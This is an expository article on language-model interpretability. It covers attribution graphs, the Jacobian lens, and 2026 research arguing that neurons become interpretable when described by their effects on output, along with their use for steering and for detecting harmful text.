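In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. An attribution graph shows how the model arrived at its answer to one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, which come from a trained replacement for the model's MLP layers. Each link has a number that measures the direct effect of one feature on another. To calculate these effects, the researchers fix normalization and the attention pattern (which positions in the text pass information to which) at their values for that prompt.

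In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, and the word "capital" excited features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both excited features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers labeled this last group "say Austin" to distinguish it from features that respond to the word when it appears in the text.

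Describing a unit by its inputs can easily obscure this distinction. A "say Austin" feature is active just before the word "Austin", so the words on which it fires may have nothing in common except what is likely to follow them. Someone who looked only at those words, or at the text before them, could conclude that the feature responds to an arbitrary mixture of things.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the graph by replacing the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which shows that the Texas features had helped determine its original answer.

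An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it avoids the problem of a unit whose effect changes direction from one input to another. However, it shows only what a feature did for that prompt, and learning what the feature usually does requires many graphs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced such circuits directly through a model's MLP neurons, without a trained dictionary of features. They did this for several tasks, including naming the capital of the state that a city is in, and found neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

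### Averaging over the routes through later layers

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer tool that tries to describe a vector's usual effect on the output while taking later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a way to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words.

The Jacobian here is a table showing how much each component of the stream at the end of the model changes in response to a small change in each component at an earlier layer. It therefore combines all the routes through the layers in between, as the sum of weights and slopes did for a unit with another hidden layer above it. The lens uses an average of Jacobians from many positions in many texts. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that the lens multiplies a vector by this average,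 applies the model's final normalization, and compares the result with the token vectors.

In the two-dimensional example, the later neuron turned the first neuron's contribution of (0.5, −1) into a total of (−0.5, −1). If the later neuron responds equally in every text, the Jacobian will include this change and correctly show that the first token's score falls. If it responds in only half of the texts, the average will be (0, −1), and the opposite effects on the first token will cancel, as they did for the hidden unit whose effect depended on the image.

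In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a further problem with averaging, which is that some positions give very noisy sensitivities that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts a layer's activity into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the poor ones. This version is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still applies one table per layer to every text, so it cannot show how a vector's effect depends on context.

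### The return to neurons

Much of the evidence that neurons are hard to interpret came from studying the inputs that activate them. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that neurons look more orderly when one also considers the effects of their outputs.

In October Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited the circuits research in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata notes that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

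The first of the essay's two arguments about what happens downstream concerns a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a unit for cars seemed to spread its signal across several units for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network was storing information about cars in this combination for later units to recover. But according to Cammarata, no later unit uses the combination. An experimenter might still be able to recover the information, as with deCharms and Zador's neuron that had no axon.

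The second argument is about a neuron that responds to mentions of the Titanic and to seemingly unrelated passages. In many of those passages, the next word was "boat". The tool that evaluated the neuron used only the text before each activation, so it missed the connection. Like the "say Austin" features, this neuron makes more sense in terms of the next word.

The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of an Anthropic fellowship program. They explicitly judge neurons by their contribution to the output. They interpret each neuron's writing vector with the J-lens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

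One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in a passage about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and in another about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John. The neuron's activation is negative in both passages, so it promotes the name by subtracting its writing vector. Someone who projected the vector without checking the sign of the activation would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

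Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with earlier findings that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because those inputs can require the same output. A neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions, since it can both add and subtract its vector. Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes a single description of its writing vector more reasonable.

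*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The team traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and sorted its activations into a small number of roles. Most neurons in the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

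They also tested their descriptions by switching a neuron off and then replacing its activity with values that another model had predicted from the description alone. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The description mainly covers when the neuron fires, but its score depends on the effect on later layers, so a wrong prediction lowers the score much more when the activation strongly affects those layers.

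Strong activations appear to matter most. Tigges and colleagues could set the weakest 92.2 percent to zero at each step while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest only 21.5 percent, but the largest is so much bigger that it still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Explaining a large model's prediction may therefore require describing a very large number of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

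### Which description predicts an intervention

The value of each kind of description depends on what one wants to predict. Using a neuron as a detector requires knowing only when it is active. Steering with a neuron means setting its activity directly, so its effect depends on its writing weights and the later layers, not on its reading weights. A name that accurately describes what activates the neuron can therefore be useless for steering.

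The effect of removing a neuron depends on its outgoing weights, its activation, and the other neurons in the network. In the three-token example, removing the neuron takes away a direct contribution of 1 to the first token's score when its activation is 0.5, and changes nothing when its activation is 0. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A small effect from removing one of them would therefore not show that its output-side description was wrong.

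In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering. They chose the neurons using the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Their writing vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Its reading weights determine when the model applies the vector, and its writing weights determine what the vector is.

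A vector's effect on the output can change with the vector's strength, so a single description may not be enough. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third. A vocabulary projection cannot show the dependence on strength, because doubling a vector doubles its direct changes to token scores and leaves their order the same. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to produce such effects, so ordinary neurons may seldom behave this way. Finding out whether a particular neuron does requires testing it at several strengths, including those it reaches on real text.
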